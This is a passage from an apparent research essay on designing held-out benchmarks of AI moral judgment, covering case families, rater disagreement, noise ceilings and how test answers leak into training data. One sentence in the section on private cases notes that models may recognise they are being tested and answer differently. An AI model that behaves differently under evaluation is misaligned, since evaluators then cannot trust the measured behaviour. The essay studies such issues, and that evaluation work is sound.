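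Principle splits are hard to build because the same factor can matter in one situation and not in another. *Fanciful Examples* (Stoner and Swartwood, 2017) discusses a pair of cases by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Jones sets out to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning and watches him die. The two seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan objected that a factor can make no difference in one case and still make a difference in another. In Philippa Foot's example, a rescuer hurrying to save five people may drive past a man who needs help but may not run over a man trapped in the road. A held-out set needs both cases where the factor matters and cases where it doesn't, because a model that had learned to ignore the distinction everywhere would pass a test made up only of cases like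 Rachels's.

Families also affect how much evidence a set contains. A thousand cases in families of twelve come from only about 83 stories. For a model that is right 85% of the time, the standard error of the score (its typical chance variation) is about 1.1 percentage points if the cases are unrelated. If the model always gets a whole family right or wrong together, it is about 3.9 points. Real sets will fall in between, so developers should calculate their margin of error from families rather than individual cases.

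### How earlier benchmarks chose their cases

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, introduced ETHICS, an early and widely used benchmark. The team worried that models would succeed by picking up accidental cues in the wording, so they chose the examples for one of their two test sets by difficulty. They trained two small language models on 80% of the candidate examples, then measured each model's loss, or how far its prediction was from the label, on each example in the other 20%. They did this five times with different splits, so that every example got a loss from both models. The examples with the highest average loss became the Hard Test. A sample of the rest, after extra checks for consensus, became the ordinary test set.

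*Ethic-BERT* (2025) describes the Hard Test as a way to ensure that models rely on deeper moral reasoning. That seems too generous, since the filter only removes examples that two small models found easy. A wrong label also produces a high loss. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are mislabeled and the small models are right about most of the others. The hardest 200 could then include nearly all 50, so about a quarter of that set would be mislabeled. Anyone who splits by difficulty should therefore check the labels of the hardest examples most carefully.

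Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, relied on a large dataset. They compiled the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments on everyday situations, and trained a model called Delphi on it. Delphi matched the recorded judgment on 92.8% of unseen examples, against 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading general model of the time. It could also handle small changes of detail, calling killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. But in a collection that large, an unseen example may be only a word or two away from a training example, so we can't tell how much of the 92.8% reflects copying and how much reflects transfer. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a step towards Rawls's 1951 procedure, although crowdsourced opinions needn't meet his conditions for a considered judgment.

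In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) thought that crowdworkers' stories were often carelessly written and gave researchers too little control. They instead took 62 moral stories from four cognitive science papers and 144 stories about causation from another twenty. Psychologists had written these to vary one or a few factors at a time, such as whether a death was avoidable or whether the person acting stood to benefit. Two experts recorded which factors each story contained, and 25 people answered yes or no to each story. Nie and colleagues labelled a story ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of people said yes, and 29 of the 62 moral stories fell in that range.

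*MoCa* tested models on these stories without training them on the set. GPT-4 matched the label on 41.9% of the moral stories, and Delphi on 22.6%. The 22.6% is far below 92.8%, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because *MoCa* has a third possible answer and far fewer cases. Newer models agreed with people more often overall, but the recorded factors showed a difference that the overall scores didn't, which is that the models weighed those factors quite differently from people. A revision could likewise score higher while giving more and more weight to whether the person acting benefits.

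Researchers still use the older collections because they are large and familiar, but newer methods have replaced them as serious tests. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, note that models are approaching the top scores on them and may have trained on them. Some researchers now generate new dilemmas for each test. Others hide the moral issue among irrelevant details, or grade a model's reasoning as well as, or instead of, its verdict.

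### Clear cases and hard ones

Clear cases are the best for detecting when a revision has made the model worse. Suppose the set has 600 cases on which nearly everyone agrees, and the starting model matches the panel on 590. A revision that matches on 560 disagrees with the panel on thirty more verdicts that people find obvious, and hardly any of those labels will be wrong. But even a perfect revision could match on only ten more cases, and some of those ten may be mislabeled.

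A test can detect improvement only on cases that the model may still get wrong. Many of these are novel or unsettled, so their labels are the least reliable. A higher score on them is weaker evidence of progress, because the expected gain in score shrinks as the panel's reliability approaches that of a coin toss.

Cases that are easy for people and hard for models are especially valuable because the labels are reliable and the model has room to improve. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found signs of such cases in *Discerning What Matters* (2026). They gave six models twelve published moral stories and twelve unpublished stories in which the relevant facts were scattered among irrelevant ones. In each experiment, nearly 600 members of the public compared pairs of answers, some from models and some from lay people. On the published stories, no model did worse than the lay people on any of five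 measures. On the unpublished stories, three of the six did worse at identifying the morally relevant facts. The estimates imply that assessors would choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer over a lay person's about 53% of the time on the published stories and 41% on the unpublished ones.

The new stories were both unpublished and noisier, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. AI companies have also since replaced all six models. But other work also suggests that irrelevant detail is a problem. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* cites a finding by Shaw and colleagues that incidental emotional context can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. Developers can therefore make a clear case harder, without making its label less reliable, by hiding the decisive fact in an ordinary account of someone's day.

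### Real cases and invented ones

Rawls wanted actual conflicts of a familiar kind, and few benchmarks provide them. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 54% used artificial dilemmas, 35% used staged everyday scenarios, and only 20% used real cases (some papers used more than one kind). Real cases have the awkward details that a writer would leave out. But many are already on the internet, the people involved may have told only one side, and nobody can change one fact to see whether the verdict changes too.

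Stoner and Swartwood defend even wildly invented cases. They say that a good example must produce a definite belief in most of its audience, that the belief must remain credible after some reflection, and that it must conflict with the view under examination. Strangeness matters little. In one of their examples, a seven-legged alien with a snout lands on Earth and asks the way to the library, and almost anyone can say whether one may kill and eat it to see how it tastes. But they could not judge a case of Derek Parfit's about falling wreckage, in which you could save your child at the cost of a stranger's leg and save yourself at the cost of her other leg. They blame its intricacy and its missing information, such as why the stranger refuses.

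The first two criteria are useful for choosing held-out cases. A developer could drop any case on which raters can't form a verdict, or form one but abandon it after a little thought. The alien story would meet both criteria, and would be good for detecting whether a model had started to treat only humans as morally important.

The rest of their defence is harder to apply to a held-out test. One objection is that reactions to fantastical cases are the wrong kind of data for a theory about real life, just as we learn nothing about insects by pointing a good microscope at cartoons. Stoner and Swartwood reply that the cases are meant only to show people that two of their own beliefs conflict, not to supply data, and that this requires no moral expertise. Developers can't give this reply, because a held-out test treats verdicts as data and depends on the judges' competence.

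Stoner and Swartwood also discuss Henry Shue's complaint about stories in which torture is certain to reveal a ticking bomb. Such stories add convenient features and remove inconvenient ones, so they are a poor guide to real interrogations, where the suspect may be the wrong person and torture may produce false information. Stoner and Swartwood agree that nobody should base policy on these stories, but think the stories can still serve as counterexamples to the claim that torture is always wrong in principle. A model's sensible verdict on such a story therefore gives a developer little evidence of what the model would conclude about a more realistic case.

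A reasonable compromise is to base most families of cases on real conflicts, disguise the people, and invent the variants. This gives the developer realistic detail and control over individual facts. The developer still needs to invent whole families for situations that haven't happened yet.

### What a matching verdict misses

Even a good case can test little if its author has already picked out the facts that matter. A typical test story is a few sentences long, and nearly every fact in it is relevant to the answer. Snoswell and colleagues call this moral packaging, and they compare it to doing 99% of the work for the model and then grading it on the last 1%. A person who needs advice may not know which facts matter, and a model acting on its own has to detect a moral problem among emails, files and web pages. Only one of the 69 papers gave models anything like a raw stream of information.

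They also object to scoring models on their verdicts. All but one of the papers did this, and 75% compared the verdicts with some reference standard. Kilov and colleagues give the analogy of a system that perfectly predicts how people answer arithmetic questions. It would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so nobody would call it good at arithmetic. Galatolo and colleagues add that a correct verdict could come from valid reasoning, a coincidence in the training data or pattern matching, and that a model which is right for bad reasons is unreliable on new cases.

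Snoswell and colleagues go further and argue that, outside extreme cases, there is no moral ground truth to match, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated problems. They would look for four things instead:

- verdicts within a reasonable range
- adequate reasons for them
- consistency between morally similar cases
- mistakes that are themselves reasonable

Their exception for extreme cases matters because an alarm relies on near-extreme cases. If a model starts to excuse cruelty, its verdict alone is cause for concern. The objection is much stronger against using verdicts on unsettled cases to measure progress. Developers can also use families of cases to test the third quality directly, by checking whether the model changes its verdict only when a relevant fact changes.

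### Rubrics for good reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) is an attempt to grade the reasoning itself, using 1,000 scenarios drawn from two existing collections of dilemmas and from ethics literature, debate cases and news. In 58.6% of them the model advises a person, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend kindly made. In the rest it has to act on its own, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

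The project recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote a rubric, or list of criteria for a good answer, for each scenario. Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, and there are 23,018 in total. Each criterion covers one thing the reasoning should do or avoid, and has a weight from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical strength. A second expert reviewed every rubric. Most criteria concern whether the model identifies the relevant considerations and reasons about them clearly and logically. Others concern whether the answer is helpful and avoids advice that is illegal or harmful. The research team planned to publish 500 scenarios and keep 500 private.

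The rubrics should reward good reasoning whatever its conclusion, and the team tested whether they do on 30 cases. Experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, and the average scores of 0.53 and 0.55 were not statistically significantly different. This result is encouraging for unsettled cases, because a model that argued well might not lose points for disagreeing with the panel.

The grading is less secure because a language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the chosen grader scored about 76 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with human experts. A revision could gain points through wording that the grader is more likely to credit. Longer answers also have more chances to meet criteria, so the team reports a second score adjusted for length.

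In a summary for Scale Labs also titled *MoReBench*, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) report that models met over 80% of the criteria for avoiding harm but fewer than half of those for integrating competing considerations. They suggest using the rubrics to train models to reason better. That may be a good use, but a developer who trained on the rubrics could no longer use them as a held-out test.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar dispute the low scores. They had models write rubrics, as the experts had done, and found that rubrics by three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the human rubrics contained. Rubrics by four much smaller models covered 81.2% to 86.2%, although those models' ordinary answers to the same cases had scored below 60%. So a model that leaves a consideration out of an answer may still be able to identify it.

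Zhu and Lazar also found faults in the human rubrics. The instructions called for criteria that fit most good answers rather than one line of argument, but by their count 44% failed this requirement. Some criteria combined two demands, such as that a solution be both suitable and humane. After they had the criteria rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This is a good reason to check rubrics before using them, but the rewritten ones may be too easy. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 on them, and the far larger GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. A test that barely separates those two is unlikely to detect the change from one round of self-improvement. GPT-5.4 also proposed the rewrites, and another of the tested models reviewed them, so developers should have people decide which criteria are too narrow. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that the rubrics can't test whether an argument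 is coherent, and that a model that does well on tidy dilemmas may still fail in messier settings.

### What to record for each case

A verdict is the easiest thing to record and to compare between versions of a model. For clear cases, developers may need nothing more, provided they keep every rater's answer and confidence along with the majority answer. They should also let raters say that the story leaves out a fact they need, because a model that asks for the missing fact may be showing better judgment than one that guesses.

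When a case is unsettled, comparing it with another in its family can give a more reliable label than a verdict would. Raters might split evenly on whether Maya did wrong when she stopped for the cyclist, for instance, but nearly all would say that staying at home for a film was worse. The developer can then check whether the model ranks the two cases the same way. Raters can also mark any verdict they consider unreasonable, so that the model loses a point only for giving one of those.

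Rubrics cost the most and depend on a fallible grader, so they make sense mainly for unsettled cases, where a verdict alone is least informative. Raters should give their verdicts before anyone asks them for reasons or shows them a rubric. Otherwise they may apply the rubric's principles, which would make the test circular.

### A specification

A held-out set of 1,000 cases could follow this plan:

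1. The set has 100 families of ten. Each contains a base case, four variants that change one relevant fact each, one that changes two, three that change only irrelevant things such as names or emotional tone, and one that buries the decisive fact in a page of ordinary detail.
2. Sixty families are clear, meaning that at least 90% of raters agree on the base case and the starting model gets it right on repeated runs. These are the alarm. The other forty are novel or unsettled and serve to measure progress. The developers report the two scores separately.
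3. About seventy families start from actual, disguised conflicts. The developers invent the other thirty.
4. No family appears in the loop's training material. Twenty families come from two topics that the developers keep out of the loop entirely, and another twenty turn on a principle that they keep out. The remaining sixty are new stories on topics and principles that the loop has practised.
5. Half the families of each kind form the validation set and half the test set.
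6. Fifteen raters judge each case, and nobody judges two cases from the same family. This takes 150 raters with 100 cases each, or 2,500 hours at ten minutes a case. A separate group compares pairs within the unsettled families.
7. For the base case of each unsettled family, one expert writes a rubric and another reviews it, before either has seen the model's answers. A fixed model from outside the loop does the grading, and people check a sample.
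8. The record for each case includes its source, topic and family, the facts that vary, every rater's verdict and confidence, and any verdicts that the raters ruled out.

A team with less money should drop the rubrics first, then cut the number of variants in each family. It should keep as many families as it can, because ten new stories would be more informative than ten more versions of Maya's promise.

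## Has the model already seen the answers?

Developers can keep held-out cases out of a self-improvement loop, but the loop starts from a model already trained on much of the internet. If that training data included the cases or people's verdicts on them, a good agreement score may only show that the model memorized them. Leakage is any route by which held-out cases or their labels influence the model before the developers score it.

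### How answers get in

The most direct leak is a verbatim copy. Someone uploads the file of cases and labels to a public website, and a company collects the page for pretraining. If the file includes the case in which Maya promised to drive her neighbour to hospital but stayed at home to watch a film, the model learns that the word "wrong" comes after that story.

A paraphrase can have the same effect. For example, an advice column may have described a missed lift to hospital, and hundreds of readers may have responded with their opinions. Famous dilemmas are the worst affected. LaCroix and Luccioni trace the trolley problem to a 1967 paper by Philippa Foot, so philosophers have been publishing answers to it for nearly sixty years. Yet in 2022, when LaCroix and Luccioni were writing, such dilemmas were the most common way to test whether an AI system is ethical.

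Developers usually look for leaks by searching the training data for wording that matches a test item, which misses paraphrases. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned open models on items with the same content as test items but different wording. Scores rose even on other items from the same benchmark that the models had not trained on, but not on related benchmarks. Training on items that resembled the test items but had different content produced no such gain. At realistic rates of contamination, paraphrases raised scores on the unseen items about as much as exact copies did, or more.

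If the same is true of moral cases, a leak from one half of a test set can inflate the score on the other half. Keeping half of MoReBench private would then offer less protection than it seems to. A small extra set of cases, written by different people in a different format, could expose the problem, since gains from the leak should not carry over to it.

The model can also learn the answers from its rewards. Many loops use a reward model, which learns from people's choices to predict which answers they will prefer. Its rewards pass on the held-out labels if it was trained on those cases, or the raters' habits if it was trained on other cases they judged. Suppose several of the raters are nurses who are strict about missed appointments. The revised model becomes strict about appointments too, and scores higher on Maya's cases without having seen any of them.

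Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found a similar effect when models do the judging. They had three large models answer 30,000 requests, trained small "student" models on each one's answers, and then had the large models judge the students against each other. Most judges favoured the student trained on their own answers. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as the judges and Mistral 7B as the student, the average bias score was 23.6%. For two evenly matched students, that means a judge gave its own student about 62% of the wins, while the other judge gave the same student about 38%. There was almost no bias between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The effect was particularly strong on subjective questions, which is a reason to be careful with any held-out test that a model grades.

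Finally, the general moral opinion behind the labels appears throughout the pretraining text. The shared view in its novels, sermons and forum arguments is that people shouldn't break an important promise for the sake of a film, and the raters grew up among people who think the same.

### What leakage does to the score

Suppose the answers to a share *c* of the cases leaked. The model matches the label on a fraction *m* of the leaked cases and a fraction *g* of the rest. Its agreement score is then *cm* + (1 − *c*)*g*.

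| | *c* | *m* | *g* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 84.2% |
| Real gain of 5 points on clean cases | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 87.2% |
| No gain, but the model recalls 10% more of the answers | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 86.5% |
| Real loss of 25 points on clean cases | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 69.2% |

Leakage adds 9.2 points to the starting model's score, assuming the leaked cases would otherwise have been as hard for it as the clean ones. It also makes every later change look smaller than it is. A true gain of 5 points shows as 3, and a true loss of 25 shows as 15, so an alarm set for a fall of 20 points would not go off. A revision that has only become more likely to repeat memorised answers appears to gain 2.3 points, nearly as much as the 3 points shown for the revision that really improved.

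Leakage also penalises a model for correcting a memorised mistake. In a set of 1,000 cases, 400 would have leaked. Suppose the panel was wrong about 20 of those, and the starting model had memorised all 20 wrong answers. If a revised model works out the right answer to 15 of them, it agrees with the panel on 15 fewer cases. If it also starts to agree with the panel on 30 clean cases, and the panel is right about those, its total agreement rises by only 15 cases even though it has improved on 45.

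Nobody can correct for this without knowing what fraction of the cases leaked. If *m*, the model's agreement on leaked cases, is 0.98 and the overall score is 84.2%, its agreement on clean cases is about 81% if a fifth of the cases leaked and about 70% if half did.

### Is moral education a kind of leakage?

General opinion influences the model on every case, but this influence is better described as moral education than as leakage. Leakage is a problem because it makes the score a poor guide to how the model would judge a new case. Memorising the verdict on Maya doesn't prepare a model for a new story, but learning from a million conversations why people mind about broken promises does, and the score reflects that fairly. People learn morality in much the same way, and we don't discount a juror's verdict because her parents taught her that stealing is wrong.

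Prior exposure to the answers weakens any claim that the panel provides independent confirmation. Suppose the panel and the model are each right about 80% of yes-or-no cases and err independently. When they agree, they are right about 94% of the time, because both are right on 64% of cases and both are wrong on only 4%. If the model merely repeats an opinion the panel shares, their agreement adds no evidence, and they are right 80% of the time. If it repeats the shared opinion on half the cases and judges the rest independently, they are right about 86% of the time when they agree. Real models probably fall somewhere between full repetition and full independence, but nobody knows where.

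The labels can be independent of the self-improvement loop, but the same culture produced both the raters and the pretraining text. If the labels serve as an alarm, independence from the loop is enough, because the alarm only has to detect whether the loop has moved the model away from where its earlier training left it. The shared culture is a bigger problem if the labels are used to measure progress. A model pretrained on the letters of Kant's neighbours would have shared their view of marriage, so its agreement with them would not have been evidence that the view was right.

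A shared education can also make two sets of judgments look more alike than they are. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites a study in which a model's average moral ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's. Yet the model's rating differed from the human average on most scenarios, and its ratings covered a much narrower range. A model can achieve a high correlation by putting acts in roughly the right order, and a general sense of what people disapprove of may be enough for that. Models can also reproduce many human labels before being trained on any, so a high starting score is unsurprising.

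Developers could try to separate judgment from repetition by having the starting model predict what most people would say about each case. Where the prediction differs from the panel's considered verdict, a revision that moves towards the panel does more than repeat the predicted common view. Such cases will be few, though, and someone should check their labels first, as with the hardest examples in ETHICS.

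### Looking for traces of the cases

A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that benchmark creators put in every copy of their files. Companies can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string, it has almost certainly trained on such a document. But the string helps only if companies look for it, and people can copy a case into a blog post without it, so a model that can't complete the string may still have seen the cases.

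Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order of the items instead. If the creators of a benchmark shuffled it at random before publishing it, a model that never saw the file has no reason to prefer the published order. A model that memorised the file does. The test divides the file into blocks, say 50 blocks of 20 cases. For each block it calculates

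*s* = log *p*(published order) − average log *p*(shuffled orders),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the whole text of the block in that order. Without leakage, *s* should average zero across the blocks. If its average is clearly above zero, the file was in the training data, and the method puts a known limit on the rate of false alarms.

To measure the test's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on text in which they had planted benchmarks, most with about 1,000 items. The test clearly detected benchmarks that appeared ten times. It needed around four copies to be reliable, and it missed benchmarks that appeared only once. When the researchers ran the test on well-known open models of the time, they found little sign of widespread copying.

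The test needs the model's probabilities, which outsiders often can't get, and it catches only verbatim copies of the file. Case families can also cause false positives. If all twelve of Maya's cases are listed together, even a model that has never seen them will assign that order a higher probability than one that scatters them among other stories. Developers should therefore shuffle the cases once, mixing the families, and always store and share them in that order. This takes no extra work and makes it possible to recognise a leaked file later.

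Membership inference is a broader group of methods for judging whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A simple version checks whether the model assigns the text a higher probability than similar texts it can't have seen. This is harder to apply to moral cases, because short stories about promises and hospitals are predictable even to a model that hasn't seen them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that even signals that are clear at first weaken after later reinforcement learning.

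Researchers can also test directly what a model remembers. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four psychological questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to concerns such as harm and loyalty. They hid the most informative word in each item and asked the models to supply it. On average the models got 39% of the words right, and GPT-5 got 79%. When asked to write out an item from only the questionnaire's name and the item's number, the average model came no closer to the real wording than a general definition of the trait would, while GPT-5 came much closer.

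Han and colleagues also count it as a sign of contamination that models could identify which trait each item measured and choose answers to reach a target score. The best models missed the target by 0.1 to 0.2 points on average, compared with 1.73 for random answers to a five-point questionnaire. This is weaker evidence of memorization, because anyone who understands a question about loyalty can tell which answer sounds most loyal. But it does show that a model can produce whatever moral profile someone asks for. The moral questionnaire showed less contamination than the two most popular questionnaires, which the researchers attribute to how widely those two circulate online.

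### Rewriting the cases

Changing a case should reveal whether a model relies on memory. Its verdict should change if developers alter the meaning but keep most of the words, and stay the same if they reword the case but keep the meaning.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier finding that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 published moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's, where 1 would be perfect. They suspected that the wording of these scenarios was common in training data, so they changed the meaning of 30 of them by altering a few words, or sometimes a single letter. A man who cut off a village elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". A campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to free rightfully convicted prisoners.

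They then collected ratings from 374 people and four models, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The correlation between people's ratings and each model's was at least 0.97 on the original scenarios, but between 0.46 and 0.64 on the altered ones. People's average rating of the beard case rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while the average rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, hardly changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all 30 scenarios, people's ratings shifted by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42.

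These models are old or small, and current ones may do much better. Some of the altered scenarios, such as the one about a man who stops his wife from leaving Earth, are so odd that people disagreed widely about them. Schröder and colleagues also did not check whether the original scenarios were in the training data. A model that responds to the phrase "cut the beard off" and ignores the rest of the sentence would make the same mistake without having memorised anything. But whether or not memorisation is the cause, a revision with this fault would score well on familiar cases and badly on new ones. Testing it on variants that change one relevant fact should reveal the fault.

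In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) varied 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole while trying to keep their meaning the same. On this Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eleven variants of each post. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) then judged who was at fault, producing 129,156 judgments of the variants. On a smaller sample, van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the posts unchanged and varied how they asked for the verdict.

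| Change | Example | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | Mention that the weather was warm | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | Add that most people think the narrator overreacted | 10.8% |
| Point of view | Tell the story in the third person | 24.3% |
| Order of the answer | Ask for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| No set format | Show only the story and infer a verdict from the reply | 55.0% |

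Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose posts from January to March 2025 to reduce overlap with the models' training data, so the models had probably never seen most of them. Evidently, 24.3% of verdicts can flip when the wording changes even if the models haven't memorised the answers.

Some of the flips are noise. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the same unaltered post three times, GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on 3.9% of posts and DeepSeek V3 on 13.4%. They conclude that surface edits had about as much effect as asking again. That is fair for the models overall, but GPT-4.1 flipped on 7.3% of surface edits, nearly twice its rate on repeated runs.

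Other flips may be reasonable responses to a changed story. Two reviewers checked 100 variants and found that all of them kept the core conflict, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that a change of point of view can alter how deliberate an act seems or how close the people seem. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models gave the verdict that nobody was at fault. When the man's closing question was changed to "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four gave the verdict that he was at fault. The rhetoric may have swayed the models, or they may have inferred that he tends not to listen. Flips were also concentrated in unclear cases like this one. Verdicts that everyone was at fault flipped 50.6% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that only the other person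 was at fault.

To learn anything about memorisation from flipped verdicts, developers need to compare published cases with new ones. They could rewrite 200 of each in the same way. If 33% of verdicts flip on the published cases and 25% on the new ones, memorisation is a plausible explanation for the 8-percentage-point difference, provided the two groups are equally ambiguous. Steady verdicts don't rule out memorisation, because the model may recognise a famous dilemma under any wording.

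Rewriting can also be a remedy. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, say that models have trained extensively on r/AmItheAsshole. They gathered 22,451 posts from after the cut-off of the GPT models they tested and had GPT-4o-mini retell each one without the forum's jargon. They then asked the same model three times whether each retelling came from the forum, and kept only the 1,618 (7.2%) that it never recognised. This filter is stricter than necessary, since a model can recognise a forum's style without remembering a particular post. Another drawback is that the remaining dilemmas are presumably unlike the rest.

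Automatic rewriting can also invalidate the labels. In an example from *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025), an item from a standard test asks whether it is clearly wrong to leave a hotel iron on or to abandon one's family. A program meant to refresh the item turned it into a question about how contemporary ethics defines moral wrong, and gave an answer that a human expert rejected. The expert's preferred answer is also doubtful, because contemporary ethics has no single definition of moral wrong. A rewritten held-out case therefore needs new human verdicts.

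### Private, new and short-lived cases

The simplest protection is never to publish the cases. In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023), which the moral benchmark *CORDA* (2026) cites, Jacovi and colleagues advise encrypting test data before uploading it, since crawlers can't read an encrypted file without the password. Unpublished cases can still leak. Raters may describe a memorable case online, and a developer who tests another company's model sends that company every case, which it may store. The labels should stay on a separate system that the model and its training software can't reach. The people who label the held-out set shouldn't also supply data for the reward model.

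If the test cases are secret, outsiders can't check a model's score on them. A developer could let an independent group hold the set and run the test, or publish a sample of families and then stop using them. Even if the set stays private, scoring a model on it and acting on the result reveals a little about its labels each time. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and answer differently than they would elsewhere.

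Using cases written after the training cut-off rules out verbatim copies, at least for models that can't search the web. It doesn't rule out paraphrases, because people keep having the same quarrels about weddings and inheritances, and it doesn't prevent a model from having learned general opinion in training. The protection is also temporary. The posts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used were new to most models in early 2025, but a model trained in 2026 may well have been trained on them and their comments.

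New cases may also be easier or harder than old ones, so a lower score on a new set doesn't prove that the old set leaked. An older model, trained before either set was written, can help distinguish a difference in difficulty from leakage. Suppose it scores 80% on the old set and 78% on the new one, while the current model scores 90% and 82%. The new set seems to be about 2 points harder, which leaves 6 points of the current model's 8-point drop unexplained. Leakage is the obvious explanation, but a self-improvement loop that trained the model on topics from the old set could produce the same gap.

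Since every set goes stale, developers should plan to retire cases. They could replace 25 families in a set of 100 each year, starting with any whose cases have left their own systems. Rating the new families would take about 625 hours a year, a quarter of the time needed for the full set. Developers can use the retired families for training or publish them so that outsiders can examine the labels, but they shouldn't put them back in the test.

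## What is the right score when the human raters disagree?

Suppose fifteen people have judged each held-out case. In one case, Maya broke a promise to her neighbour so that she could help an injured cyclist. Nine raters think she did wrong, and six think she didn't. A model that judges she did nothing wrong disagrees with the majority but agrees with the other six raters. Whether it should lose a point depends partly on why the raters disagree.

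### Why raters disagree

Some raters carelessly skim the story or click the wrong button, and might answer differently tomorrow. Sometimes the story is ambiguous. If it says that Maya "let her neighbour know", one rater may think she phoned before the appointment and another that she apologised afterwards. Raters also fill gaps in a story with different facts, such as whether anyone else was there to help the cyclist. Others agree on every fact but disagree about whether a promise to a neighbour matters more than a stranger's injury.

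Carelessness is the only cause of disagreement that is plainly noise. If raters disagree because the case is ambiguous or missing facts, the fault is in the case, and the developer can often fix it by rewriting the case and collecting new verdicts. A real moral difference will remain however well the case is written. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, points out that machine learning projects usually try to minimise all variation in labels, which assumes that each item has one true answer. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites several studies that found that disagreement about a text can reflect real differences of interpretation.

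Developers can partly separate these causes. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, told their raters to assume ordinary circumstances and not to add facts to the story. This probably removes some factual disagreement, although people can also disagree about what is ordinary. Letting raters say that a fact is missing may help less than hoped. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, collected 32,766 personal stories from r/AmItheAsshole with the forum's verdicts, and only 2.1% of judgments in the part they tallied asked for more information. Asking raters what they had assumed would probably reveal more.

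Developers can detect careless raters by giving them a few of the same cases again some weeks later. A common alternative is to score each rater's reliability by how well they agree with the others, as Lourie and colleagues did when they vetted workers for a second collection. That catches people who click at random, but it may also exclude a careful person who holds an unpopular view.

### The noise ceiling

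Suppose a share *p* of people would say that an act is wrong. A model that answers "wrong" matches a randomly chosen person with probability *p*, and one that answers "not wrong" matches with probability 1 − *p*. The best single answer therefore matches with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). Switching between the two answers can't improve on this, because it only averages the two probabilities.

The noise ceiling is the highest agreement score that any model can reach on average, given that raters disagree. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 cases, 95% of people would give the more popular verdict on 600 cases, 75% on 300 and 55% on the last 100. If one randomly chosen rater labels each case, a model that always gives the more popular verdict will match an average of 570 + 225 + 55 = 850 labels. No model can do better on average, so the ceiling is 85%.

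The starting model in the thousand-case example matched 850 labels. If each label had come from one rater, that could have been the best expected score, because the model might already have given the more popular verdict every time. In that case, a revision could reach 868 only by switching to unpopular verdicts that particular raters happened to give, which would suggest leakage or luck.

### What a panel changes

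A panel's majority verdict is more stable than one person's, but it can still differ from the verdict that most people would give. If 75% of people would call an act wrong, a panel of five returns the minority verdict when at least three of its members belong to the other 25%. The probability of that is

10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 0.104,

or about 10%. The table gives this probability for other panel sizes, along with the resulting ceiling for the 1,000 cases.

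| Raters per case | Minority verdict when people split 95–5 | When they split 75–25 | When they split 55–45 | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 45% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 16% | 43% | 90.6% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 10% | 41% | 92.8% |
| 15 | under 0.1% | 2% | 35% | 96.0% |

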